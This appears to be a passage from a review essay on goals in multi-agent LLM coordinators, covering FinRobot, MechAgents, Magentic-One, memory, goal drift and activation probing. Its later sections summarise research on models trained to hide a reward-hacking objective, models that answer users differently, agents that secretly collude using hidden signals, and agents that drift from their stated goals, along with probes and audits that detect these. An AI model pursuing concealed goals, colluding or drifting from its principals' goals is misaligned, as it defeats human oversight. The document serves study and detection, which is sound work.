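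| Director's reading | Agent | Accuracy | Speed | Score if accuracy counts 0.8 and speed 0.2 | Score if both count 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next week's price | A | 0.9 | 0.4 | **0.80** | 0.65 |
| Next week's price | B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.74 | **0.80** |
| Company's debts | A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Company's debts | B | 0.8 | 0.9 | **0.82** | **0.85** |

The weights are an explicit goal. Anyone can see from the 0.8 and 0.2 that accuracy matters four times as much as speed, and can change them if they disagree. But the weights don't determine what the user's question means. With these weights, the Director's interpretation of the question decides which agent gets the task, and Yang and colleagues describe no step in which the Director writes that interpretation down. With equal weights, agent B would get the task under either interpretation, so even a complete log of task assignments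 wouldn't show how the Director had understood the question.

The chosen agent does have written instructions. FinRobot's Market Forecaster, for example, is instructed to identify a company's positive developments and potential concerns, and to predict next week's share price. If the user wanted to know about the company's debts, the Forecaster could follow these instructions perfectly and still not help.

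### Whether the two systems lack memory

Agiollo and Omicini's conclusion that the goals exist only as vectors rests on the coordinators having no memory modules, but both systems do keep some information:

| Where | What it keeps | For how long | Whether it records goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MechAgents group chat | Task, plan, code, output and criticism | One conversation, within the model's context limit | Yes, the user's task and the planner's steps |
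| FinRobot prompt store | Prompts for the various agents | Across tasks | Yes, but general instructions, not a particular user's goal |
| FinRobot Task Scores database | How well agents' answers matched the best answers | Across tasks | No, only past performance |
| FinRobot Future Reflection storage | Agents' assessments of their own work after each task | Not specified | Not specified |

MechAgents has no separate memory store. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) lists it among systems with no context management, where the context is the whole conversation. The conversation worked as a short-term memory until it reached GPT-4's limit, which was then 8,192 tokens. Ni and Buehler continued one conversation with the smaller team up to that limit. One of the later tasks was to add a hole to "the original square domain", which makes sense only to an agent that can still read the earlier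 messages.

The user's goal is therefore explicit in MechAgents, despite the missing module. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also treats the goal as explicit. It places MechAgents among AI research assistants that pursue a goal set by a human, and in its formula for such assistants, a₀, …, a_T ~ π(· | G, tools), the goal G is an input that helps determine the actions. Smaller things stay implicit, such as the chat manager's reasons for choosing one speaker over another.

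The premise that the coordinator has no memory looks wrong for FinRobot. The Task Scores database keeps information between tasks and influences what the Director does next, which is much of what a memory module does. Yet Agiollo and Omicini's conclusion that the coordinator holds its goals implicitly fits FinRobot better than MechAgents, because none of FinRobot's stores is described as holding what the Director thinks the user wants. An agent might mention this in its self-assessment, but only after the task is over.

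### What the demonstrations left open

Neither paper measured whether its system would serve users' goals beyond the examples shown. Ni and Buehler present a few conversations but don't report success rates over repeated runs. Yang and colleagues show sample outputs but don't measure their accuracy, and neither of their two demonstrations shows the Director choosing between agents.

One of these samples is a research report that rates Nvidia's shares "hold". The shares had closed at $694.49, and the same page gives a target price of $850 to $1,100. An expected gain of at least 22% would normally suggest "buy". The report doesn't define "hold", so a reader can't tell whether the rating is a mistake or reflects the risks that the report lists.

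According to Agiollo and Omicini, coordinators such as MechAgents take each agent's intentions into account when they generate plans, to avoid conflicts. Ni and Buehler's examples show agents correcting one another, but neither they nor Yang and colleagues counted conflicts or tested whether the planner prevented any.

### How later systems check their work

Engineering systems with several agents now commonly let them run the code they write, according to *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (2026), a paper on the probability that structures fail. The newer designs differ mostly in how they look for errors that don't stop the code from running.

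One approach, used in *An N-Plus-1 GPT Agency for Critical Solution of Mechanical Engineering Analysis Problems* (2025), is to have several agents solve the same problem and another compare their answers. This can reveal a mistake by one of the solvers, but if they all misread the problem in the same way, their answers will agree.

In finance, *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a system in which a planner, an executor and several critics have deliberately different priorities. It succeeded in 92.1% of 522 real financial analysis sessions, and the error rate fell from 75% to 7.9%. Since 392 of the 522 sessions needed correcting along the way, the 75% seems to be the share of those sessions, not the error rate of a separate system without critics. The corrections added 38.6% to the computing cost.

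Lei and colleagues' MarkovSim, published in October 2026, does the same kind of engineering work as MechAgents but settles the goal before any agent writes code. One agent asks the engineer for missing details and drafts a specification. A second agent then writes a plan that gives each step an objective, an approach and a way to verify the result, and the engineer must approve the plan. A third agent carries out each step on a temporary copy of the model. It checks whether the code runs, then reads back values and looks at images of the model to check whether the result represents the intended physics. The step becomes permanent only if both checks pass.

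The agent that builds the model works from the plan and doesn't receive the specification again. If the plan leaves out a requirement, the agent may have no way to notice. It is therefore important to have a reviewer who can still see the original problem. In Lei and colleagues' tests, the reviewer was another AI that could see the problem statement but not the correct answers. It made 27 corrections over 18 runs, all about what the model was meant to represent, such as the direction of a load, rather than about the software.

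MarkovSim got within 10% of the published answer in 16 of the 18 runs. Lei and colleagues didn't test a version without the written plan or the checks, so it isn't clear how much these contributed. One of the two failures came from units that didn't match between steps. The agent detected the mismatch only when it extracted the results, and it damaged the model when it tried to fix it. In the other failure, MarkovSim confused tension with compression, so the stress had the right size but the wrong sign. The code still ran, the physics checks passed, and the reviewer approved the result.

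## Whether a model keeps an unstated goal between turns

Neither SMART-LLM nor FinRobot has a step for recording how the model interpreted a request. This matters little if the system acts on the interpretation within the same call. But a program may call a coordinator dozens of times on one task, and a later call may depend on a choice the model made earlier and never wrote down. Researchers have had models play guessing games to test whether such choices stay the same.

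### A secret target in twenty questions

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), one model secretly picked an item from a numbered list of ten, and a second model tried to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. The items were numbers between 0 and 99 in one version and things such as a panda or the Eiffel Tower in the other. The secret item is a very simple unstated goal, because it should determine every answer but appears nowhere in the conversation.

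After each answer, Luo and colleagues copied the conversation and asked the model for the list position of its target only in the copy. The drift rate is the number of times the named target changed divided by the number of turns, so two changes in ten turns give a rate of 20%. Another language model checked the answers in the main game for contradictions.

| Model | Numbers: drift rate | Numbers: games with contradictions | Things: drift rate | Things: games with contradictions |
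|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 43% | 11% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 29% | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 81% | 38% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 54% | 29% | 27% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 12% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 71% | 0% | 33% | 2% |

(The paper's formula would make the contradiction columns the share of games *without* contradictions, but its discussion of the results only makes sense the other way round.)

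The target changed at least once in 94% or more of the games in every case for which Luo and colleagues report this figure. In the number game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet named a different target after every turn, yet its answers never contradicted one another. Chance explains little of this, because the models without reasoning ran at the least random setting. The new questions and answers in the context were enough to change the target.

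Luo and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, to keep its target by penalising it whenever the probabilities it gave to the ten items moved away from its initial ones. The drift rate fell from 37% to 14%, but every game still contained a contradiction. After standard training on games without contradictions, only 14% of games contained one, but the drift rate was still 32%, so a model can evidently learn to give consistent answers without learning to keep a target.

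Luo and colleagues report that targets kept shifting unless the context included the target itself, but their results tables give no figures for that condition.

### How answers can agree without a target

Suppose the candidates are a polar bear, a panda, a penguin and a goldfish, and the model never settles on one. For each question, it randomly picks a candidate that fits all its earlier answers, answers for that candidate, and then forgets which one it picked.

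| Question | Candidates that fit so far | Candidate the model draws | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a bird? | All four | Panda | No |
| Does it have fur? | Polar bear, panda, goldfish | Polar bear | Yes |
| Does it eat bamboo? | Polar bear, panda | Panda | Yes |

Anyone who reads the answers will conclude that the model was thinking of a panda all along, but it based its second answer on a polar bear. Both bears fit the first two answers. If the model had sampled the polar bear again, it would have answered "no" to the third question, and its answers would have been just as consistent.

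Watching more games wouldn't expose the trick. A player who picks a target at random and keeps it will pick the panda, and so give these three answers, with probability 1/4. For the model that redraws, the answers have probabilities of 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, and their product is also 1/4. In general, if Sₜ is the set of candidates that fit after t answers, the probability of a whole game of T answers is

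|S₁|/|S₀| × |S₂|/|S₁| × … × |S_T|/|S_T₋₁| = |S_T|/|S₀|

This equals the probability that a target chosen at the start would fit all the answers. Any given game is therefore as likely with one player as with the other, whatever the questions.

Telling them apart requires asking different questions from the same point in the game. One could copy the conversation after the first two answers, then ask "Is it the polar bear?" in one copy and "Is it the panda?" in the other. A player with a fixed target says "yes" in exactly one copy. The model that redraws says "yes" in both with probability 1/4 and in neither with probability 1/4.

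### Hangman words, illnesses and numbers

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested whether four open models kept a secret fixed between turns without stating it. The models either hosted a game of hangman or played a patient with a secret illness for a medical student to diagnose. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its secret. In the others, they named five candidates that fitted the conversation so far and asked whether each was the secret. A model passed if it confirmed only the secret it had revealed. The models passed in 2% to 12% of hangman games and 2% to 26% of medical ones. In the remaining games, some models denied every candidate and others confirmed several.

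Adding a memory module didn't solve the problem. With four existing modules, the pass rate in hangman never rose above 14%, though one module raised the largest GPT model's medical score from 26% to 50%. These modules store and retrieve what has come up in the conversation, but the secret never comes up. Agiollo and Omicini attribute implicit goals to the lack of a memory module, but such a module can't store a goal the model never puts into words.

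Baldelli and colleagues also prove that an agent that sees only the public conversation can't guarantee both that more than one secret remains possible and that all its answers follow from one fixed secret. If the conversation fits two secrets that require different answers to a question, the agent's probabilities for its reply are the same whichever secret is the true one, because they depend only on the conversation and the question. They therefore can't be right for both secrets. The proof assumes that either secret could have been the true one. A model that picked the number 7 in every game would be an exception, because it could arrive at 7 again on every turn without storing anything.

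In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10. In separate conversations, they then asked whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. If a model holds a number in mind and answers honestly, its ten probabilities of saying "yes" must add up to 1. For 11 of the models, the total was below 0.05, so they almost always said "no". One version of GPT-4o scored 1.085, but this isn't evidence of memory, because a model that picks a new number for each question would also score about 1. This version said "yes" to 7 about 60% of the time, and about 90% of the time when Huang and colleagues reduced the randomness of its answers.

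In another game, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to think of an object and compare it with others for up to 250 questions, for example by saying whether it was heavier than a cat. GPT-4o got through 13.5% of games without contradicting itself. This rose to 21% when they named the object with every question, and to 27.5% when they also supplied correct rankings of the objects by weight, size and so on. They conclude that the main bottleneck is keeping the object in mind. But GPT-4o still contradicted itself in nearly three quarters of games when given both the object and the rankings, so forgetting the object can't have been its only problem.

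### Departing from a goal that is in the context

Over a long run, an agent can also depart from a goal stated plainly in its context, which researchers call goal drift. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of the context, set the agent's goal as either maximising profits or minimising carbon emissions. The agent then received news stories and stakeholder emails that favoured the other goal but contained no order to switch.

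All four models drifted to some extent. When the prompt only stated the profit goal, their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 (no drift) to 1. Drift fell significantly when the prompt added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore emissions. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

Newer models resist this pressure better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation and measured drift at each step t as

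GDₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 × (G − M)/B

where G is the money in stocks that serve the goal, M is the money in stocks that serve the competing goal, and B is the total budget. With $80 in the right stocks and $20 in the wrong ones, the score is 0.2. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B all stayed at or near 0 for 30 steps, while the older GPT-4o-mini drifted.

Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, with the whole transcript in their context. The system prompt still stated the correct goal, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further away from it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning usually recognised the goal but struggled to realign the portfolio with it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. In a second simulation, set in an emergency room, inheriting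 a transcript had a different effect, so these results may not carry over to other tasks.

In another test, Menon and colleagues had a model pursue profits for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. They were no longer instructed to, but their context still held their earlier trades and messages, along with new emails arguing for profits. A coordinator that rereads its old plans could likewise keep following a goal the user has since changed.

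### Hidden reasoning text

Reasoning models can keep a secret target by writing it in their reasoning text, which the other player doesn't see. When Baldelli and colleagues kept all of this text in the context, the same four models passed in 82% to 98% of hangman games. The medical results ranged from 16% to 82%. When the researchers deleted the text after each turn, the models could not look up what they had chosen.

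Baldelli and colleagues write that chat systems discard reasoning between turns, but this is no longer true of the newest models. By default, OpenAI drops the reasoning from earlier turns for models released before GPT-5.6 and keeps it for the GPT-5.6 models. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, Opus models from 4.5 and Sonnet models from 4.6 keep the reasoning from all earlier turns, while older ones keep only that of the current turn. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is one of the older ones, so in Luo and colleagues' game it couldn't have looked up a target in its earlier reasoning. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* states that the company's models ignore reasoning from an earlier turn unless the model used a tool in that turn. Google's Gemini models return their reasoning in encrypted form, and according to Google's *Thought signatures*, the developer has to send it back for the model to keep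 the full context.

Even with the newest models, a coordinator can easily lose its reasoning. To keep it, the program has to send back the complete history, which a coordinator such as SMART-LLM doesn't do because it builds a new prompt for each stage. Reasoning can also be lost when the program switches models. GPT-5.6 models can't use reasoning from GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that Claude Opus 5.5 can't read the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1. On Anthropic's newest models, if the program edits an earlier message, perhaps to shorten a long history, the request may fail or go ahead without the reasoning that followed that message.

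A goal that survives this way is still hard to check, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic shows developers the full reasoning. The goal may exist as text that is available to the model but not to the developer, so Agiollo and Omicini's complaint applies to some of these systems for a reason they didn't consider.

### What a coordinator can lose

None of these experiments used a coordinator agent, and real tasks give a model more clues about its earlier choices than a guessing game does. But a coordinator makes many choices that it has no reason to announce. The party planner might make these on Monday and need them again on Friday:

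| Unstated choice | What the Friday call can read | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A priority: a short journey for the guests matters more than a low price | "Book the hall on Station Road" | The hall cancels, and the coordinator books a cheap one far away |
| A trade-off: a small hall, to leave money for a magician | "Book the small hall" and "Hire a magician for up to $150" | The magician cancels, and the coordinator spends the money on decorations when it could have moved the party to a larger hall |
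| A reason for an assignment: one worker agent handles the invitations because it has the parents' phone numbers | "Send the invitations" | That agent fails, and the coordinator passes the job to one that doesn't have the numbers |

If the model makes the same choice every time, such as the number 7, it will probably make it again on Friday even if nobody recorded it. The model may also infer a choice from its orders, for example if everything it has booked is near the station. It is most likely to lose a choice when several options were reasonable and the orders fit all of them. A written plan can preserve these choices too, but only if it includes the reasons as well as the actions.

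If the parent asks on Friday why the coordinator chose Station Road, the model can give a reason that fits everything in its context, such as the price, much as the model in the guessing game can end up with a panda. The price may not have been its reason on Monday. But the reply is now part of the conversation, so if Station Road cancels, the coordinator may look for the cheapest hall because of it.

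## Reading goals and plans from a model's activations

The reason the party planner gives on Friday may not be the one it acted on, so an inspector might learn more from Monday's activations, if somebody saved them before the call ended. This would help only if the activations contained a goal in a recognisable form, and it isn't obvious why a model trained to predict text would represent goals at all.

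In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) claims that language models sometimes form partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text in their context, and that these representations influence what the models write next. Andreas reasons that a writer's beliefs and goals affect what they write, so a model that can infer them from the opening of a document will predict the rest better.

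Andreas demonstrates this with a made-up encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe a set of statements A, a third believe a different set B, and the rest believe both, contradictions included. Each article consists of ten statements that its author believes, with no label for the author's type. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 such articles. A linear probe predicted the author's type with 98% accuracy from the model's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas started the model with the average internal state for A articles, it wrote as an A author would 89% of the time.

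Research on real text has found narrower cases. In a model trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, the value of a single neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive, and fixing that value changed the tone of the reviews the model wrote. The evidence about desires is less direct. When a prompt introduced a careful "Professor Smith" who wanted to answer truthfully, the share of true answers rose from about 38% to 58%, but that experiment changed only the text, without testing whether the model represented the desire internally. Andreas also points out that a model starts without being committed to any set of beliefs and becomes committed to one as the text accumulates. This fits the guessing games, where models answered questions without having settled on a target.

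### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the party planner has registered that a guest can't eat nuts. The researcher runs the model on many party requests, labels each one according to whether it involves an allergy, and saves the activation vector h that the model computes at a chosen layer and token. A linear probe gives each possible label c a score

score(c) = w_c · h + b_c

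and picks the label with the highest one. Training adjusts the numbers w_c and b_c until the probe gets most of the labels right, while the language model's own weights stay the same. The researcher then tests the probe on requests it hasn't seen, ideally with different wording, so that it can't succeed just by recognising particular phrases.

A non-linear probe, usually a small neural network, can find information that no weighted sum of the activations would give, such as whether exactly one of two features is present. But the more a probe can compute, the less its success reveals about the model, because a powerful enough probe could infer the allergy from activations that merely record the words. If a linear probe succeeds, the model's later layers could extract the same information with an equally simple operation. Information that only a non-linear probe can find may be in a form that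 the model can't easily use.

### An agent in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined probes with tests of behaviour in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Their agent, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, had to cross a grid to a goal square. At every step it received the whole grid as text and chose to move up, down, left or right. The prompt explicitly stated the goal and asked for the shortest route. The researchers studied how the model represented and pursued this goal.

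On the smallest grids, 7 by 7 cells, 97.3% of the agent's moves were on a shortest route, compared with 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the agent was responding to the task rather than favoring a particular direction.

In some grids, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key, which was no longer needed. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. In another layout, with two equally short routes and a key on one of them, it took the key in 67% of runs, but the paper does not report how often it chose that route without the key there.

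Nobody had given the agent the goal of collecting keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. However, the prompt for these grids explained how keys work, including that the agent must pick one up before opening a door, so some of the attraction may have come from the prompt. Arghal and colleagues found this unstated goal by watching the agent's behavior. Their probes couldn't have detected it because they had labels for walls, open cells, the agent and the goal cell, but none for keys.

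### Decoding the map

To find out what the model represented about its surroundings, Arghal and colleagues saved its activations just before it began reasoning about a move and just after it finished. They trained probes to predict each cell's contents from these activations. On 11-by-11 grids, using the activations from before reasoning, the non-linear probe classified about 75.7% of cells correctly and the linear probe about 39.1%. The non-linear probe often marked several neighbouring cells as the goal, but its top prediction was on average less than two steps from the actual goal, even on the largest grids.

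Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map non-linearly, but their linear probe could hardly have found a linear map. To ask about a particular cell, they added its coordinates x and y to the probe's input, which gives a linear probe the form

score(c) = w_c · h + u_c x + v_c y + b_c

In a linear probe, the activations h and the cell's coordinates contribute separately to the score for "goal", so a change in h raises or lowers that score by the same amount in every cell. The probe therefore can't place the goal at the top left of one grid and the bottom right of another, even if h contains the goal's coordinates in the simplest linear form. A non-linear probe can, because it can combine h and the coordinates. When the probes predicted the number of steps to the goal, which requires no coordinates, the linear one was off by 3.4 steps on average and the non-linear one by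 3.2.

The decoded maps also help interpret the agent's mistakes, which could come from pursuing a different goal or from being wrong about where the goal is. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the map the probe decoded. Some of these matches must be due to chance, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open grid. Still, the result suggests that some of the agent's failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a different goal.

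### Decoding the plan

A separate decoder predicted the agent's next ten moves from one set of activations. It produced all ten at once, because a decoder that produced them one by one could have built a sensible route from its own earlier predictions. The table compares its next-move results with those of the non-linear probes.

| Prediction | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each cell | 75% correct | 60% correct |
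| Next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
| Steps to the goal | Off by 3.2 on average | Off by 2.7 on average |

Using activations saved before the model reasoned, the decoder got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases. It did worse with activations saved afterwards. Random guessing would succeed in 0.1% of cases, but anyone who knew that routes often continue in a straight line could also beat that. Arghal and colleagues think that reasoning shifts the information in the model's activations away from the surroundings and the longer route and towards the next move. If so, what an inspector can find depends on whether the activations were saved before or after reasoning.

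Arghal and colleagues note that the model has usually settled on a move by the end of its reasoning. The decoder still got that move wrong a third of the time, so a probe's failure to find a plan is weak evidence that the model has none.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Arghal and colleagues also tested whether changing the activations would change the agent's move. They ran the model on two versions of a grid that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once did change it, but only at certain tokens, such as those describing the grid. That is close to showing the model a different grid, so it doesn't reveal which activations the agent's decision depended on.

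In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that decoding a model's future output isn't enough to show that it plans. A probe could predict the future output of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though this requires no planning. They count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation that both causes it to produce a particular word later and shapes the words leading up to it.

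Hanna and Ameisen tested for planning with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Qwen-3 14B usually chose correctly. When they switched off the features that represented "accountant", the model became less likely to write "an", so it had been using those features to choose the article. But when Qwen-3 models completed rhyming couplets, even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. This is good evidence of planning over a few words, but not of planning something as extended as a party.

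### Looking for a goal that nobody has named

A researcher must already have the nut-free requirement in mind to train a probe for it. More often, an inspector needs to find out what a model's goal is without a list of candidates.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, getting a high score in a way that the designers of the scoring didn't intend. Teams of auditors then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found it.

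A newer method works without labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector h in words, and another copy to reconstruct the vector from the description z alone. Training reduces the average error

‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructed vector. A description that leaves out important information leads to a poor reconstruction, so the first copy learns to include it. The finished systems accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

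Researchers at Anthropic tried this method on the model from the 2025 study, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motivation led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. This time the auditor was an AI agent. In earlier experiments, tools for examining the model's internals had helped auditors by leading them to the training data behind its behaviour. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an auditor with the new method found the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to that data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. The descriptions the method produces can be false. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text the model had read.

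Prompting a model can be a better way to find its hidden behaviour than examining its activations. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it was trained not to admit, and had an AI auditor make ten guesses about each model. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue. Tools that use activations helped with some models but never matched the best prompting tools. The auditor identified one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a tool that breaks activations into interpretable features, and 15 with the generated openings.

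Another option is to ask the model whether it has a hidden goal and use a probe to check whether the answer is a lie. This requires labelled examples of lies but not of the goal. Results are usually given as an AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of eight models with hidden goals. One of these models was trained to stay close to normal when it talked to users of a free service. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free users, at the same rate of false alarms.

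Lie detection also depends on the model representing its answer as a lie. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two equally hostile models. Probes detected the one that concealed its hostility but missed the one that justified it.

### Probes on groups of agents

All these experiments examine one model at a time, usually with a goal the researchers chose. No published study appears to have probed a coordinator agent while it directed other agents. The closest experiments look for secret collusion among agents of equal rank. *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes tracing failures such as groupthink to components inside the models, but doesn't report doing so.

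In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) ran a probe on every agent in a group and combined the scores. They trained the probes on committees in which some members had secret instructions to collude. They then tested them on a new task, a blackjack game in which colluders used hidden signals to share information about the cards. The best method for each model reached an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00. The probes transferred only partly to groups that had begun colluding without instructions.

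Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, suspected that collusion probes detect the instruction to collude rather than the decision to do it. In their experiment, committees of three to eight agents discussed a case for four rounds and then voted. Some agents had secret instructions to push for the option that the evidence didn't support. Others had the same instructions plus a note that they had decided to refuse, and they did refuse. The best probe separated colluders from refusers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instructions and private messages from the context and recomputed the activations, the AUROC fell to 0.61.

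The researchers also gave agents identical prompts and let them decide for themselves whether to collude. A probe trained on these decisions couldn't rely on the instructions, since every agent had the same ones. It still scored 0.73 when separating colluders from refusers with the instructions removed. The probe was weak as an alarm, and even an improved version caught only 45% of attempts to collude with false alarms in 1% of the other discussions.

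Finally, Mohsin and Rahman trained the collusive goal into some agents' weights, so that no prompt mentioned it. Their main probe achieved an AUROC of 0.995 in telling these agents apart from agents trained on honest conversations, although it may have picked up some other trace of the training. A probe can therefore respond to a goal that isn't written in the context.

The same difficulty would arise with the party planner. To find out whether it chose Hill Street Bakery for its nut-free kitchen or for its prices, a researcher would need examples of both kinds of choice. The easy way to get them is to tell some coordinators to put safety first and others to save money. But a probe trained on these examples might only detect which instruction the coordinator had received, and there is no instruction to detect when a priority is unstated. Letting coordinators choose freely avoids this problem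 but leaves the researcher without labels for the reasons behind their choices. In the committees, each agent's vote and private messages provided the labels, but the planner's cake order would be the same whether it chose the bakery for safety or for price.

### Whether implicit goals can be validated

Agiollo and Omicini's statement that implicit modelling "prevents validation" is too strong as a general claim about language models. Researchers have decoded particular goals and plans from activations, and in a few cases confirmed them by changing the activations and observing a different result. Nobody has tested the claim on coordinator agents. Researchers could start with SMART-LLM because it also runs on Llama 2, whose weights are public. MechAgents used GPT-4, whose activations are not available to outside researchers.

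A weaker version of the claim is easier to defend. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that language models encode belief, intent, truthfulness and instruction-following in overlapping features, so an auditor has no separate intent variable to inspect. In a BDI agent, deleting the entry for the nut-free cake makes the agent stop pursuing that cake. Mohsin and Rahman tried something similar by erasing the direction their probe had found from the colluders' activations. Collusion then succeeded in 26% of attempts, down from 41%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description of Claude Opus 4.6's plan to rhyme with "rabbit" so that it mentioned a mouse, then converted the edit back into a change in the activations. The model changed its rhyme about half the time.

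## Coordinators that write their goals down, and whether they act on them

Many developers don't need to look for goals in activations, because their coordinators write plans down as they work. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the best-documented examples, a Microsoft system of the same name for tasks that involve web pages, files and code. Its coordinator, the Orchestrator, directs four worker agents: one operates a web browser, one opens files, one writes code and one runs it. The Orchestrator keeps two written records, a task ledger and a progress ledger.

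### Magentic-One's two ledgers

The Orchestrator starts the task ledger by sorting what it knows into facts that the user gave or that it has verified, facts to look up, facts to work out, and educated guesses. Keeping the guesses separate lets the agents use something the model remembers from training without treating it as certain. The Orchestrator then reads a description of each worker agent and adds a plan in ordinary language, with each step assigned to an agent. For the birthday party, the task ledger might look like this:

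| Part of the ledger | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Given facts | Ten children, Saturday, one guest can't eat nuts |
| Facts to look up | Which local bakeries have nut-free kitchens |
| Facts to work out | The total cost |
| Educated guesses | Hill Street Bakery probably has a nut-free kitchen |
| Plan | The browser agent checks Hill Street's allergy policy, then orders the cake |

The Orchestrator fills in the progress ledger again at every step by answering five questions: whether the request is fully satisfied, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what instruction that agent should receive. The model answers with the task ledger and the current conversation in its context.

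These answers also determine when the Orchestrator replans:

1. If the team is going round in circles or making no progress, a counter goes up by one.
2. As long as the counter is no higher than two, the Orchestrator sends the next instruction.
3. Once the counter passes two, the Orchestrator stops and considers what went wrong, what it has learned and what to do differently.
4. It updates the facts and guesses and revises the plan. All the agents then clear their contexts and start again from the new plan.

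The reset in step 4 erases the team's discoveries unless the Orchestrator has written them down. If Hill Street cancels, the ledger still lists the nut allergy among the given facts. But it has no place for priorities or reasons, so it may not show whether the Orchestrator chose Hill Street for its kitchen or its prices.

According to *AgentX* (2025), which compares Magentic-One with a newer design, the worker agents receive the facts and the plan too. So the worker that orders the cake could read about the allergy even if its instruction didn't mention nuts.

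The plan is less binding than an intention in a BDI agent. Fourney and colleagues call it a hint, and neither the Orchestrator nor the workers have to follow it exactly. They mention a stricter alternative, in which the Orchestrator would turn its plan into a program and run it, but they didn't test this.

The ledgers also last only one task. Many tasks in WebArena, a benchmark set on simulated websites, share steps such as finding a particular user's profile. Magentic-One had to work out these steps again each time.

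### What the test without ledgers measured

Fourney and colleagues replaced the Orchestrator with a simpler one that only chose which agent spoke next, much like the chat manager in MechAgents. Performance fell by 31% on the validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. They take this as evidence that the ledgers are important.

The simpler coordinator lacked more than the ledgers, however. It also had no planning, no progress tracking, no detection of loops and no explicit instructions for the workers. The 31% is therefore the combined effect of all these features. To isolate the effect of the written record, one would need a coordinator that still planned and gave instructions but didn't carry its ledgers from one step to the next. (Removing a single worker agent cost between 21% and 39%, so the whole apparatus mattered about as much as one of the workers.)

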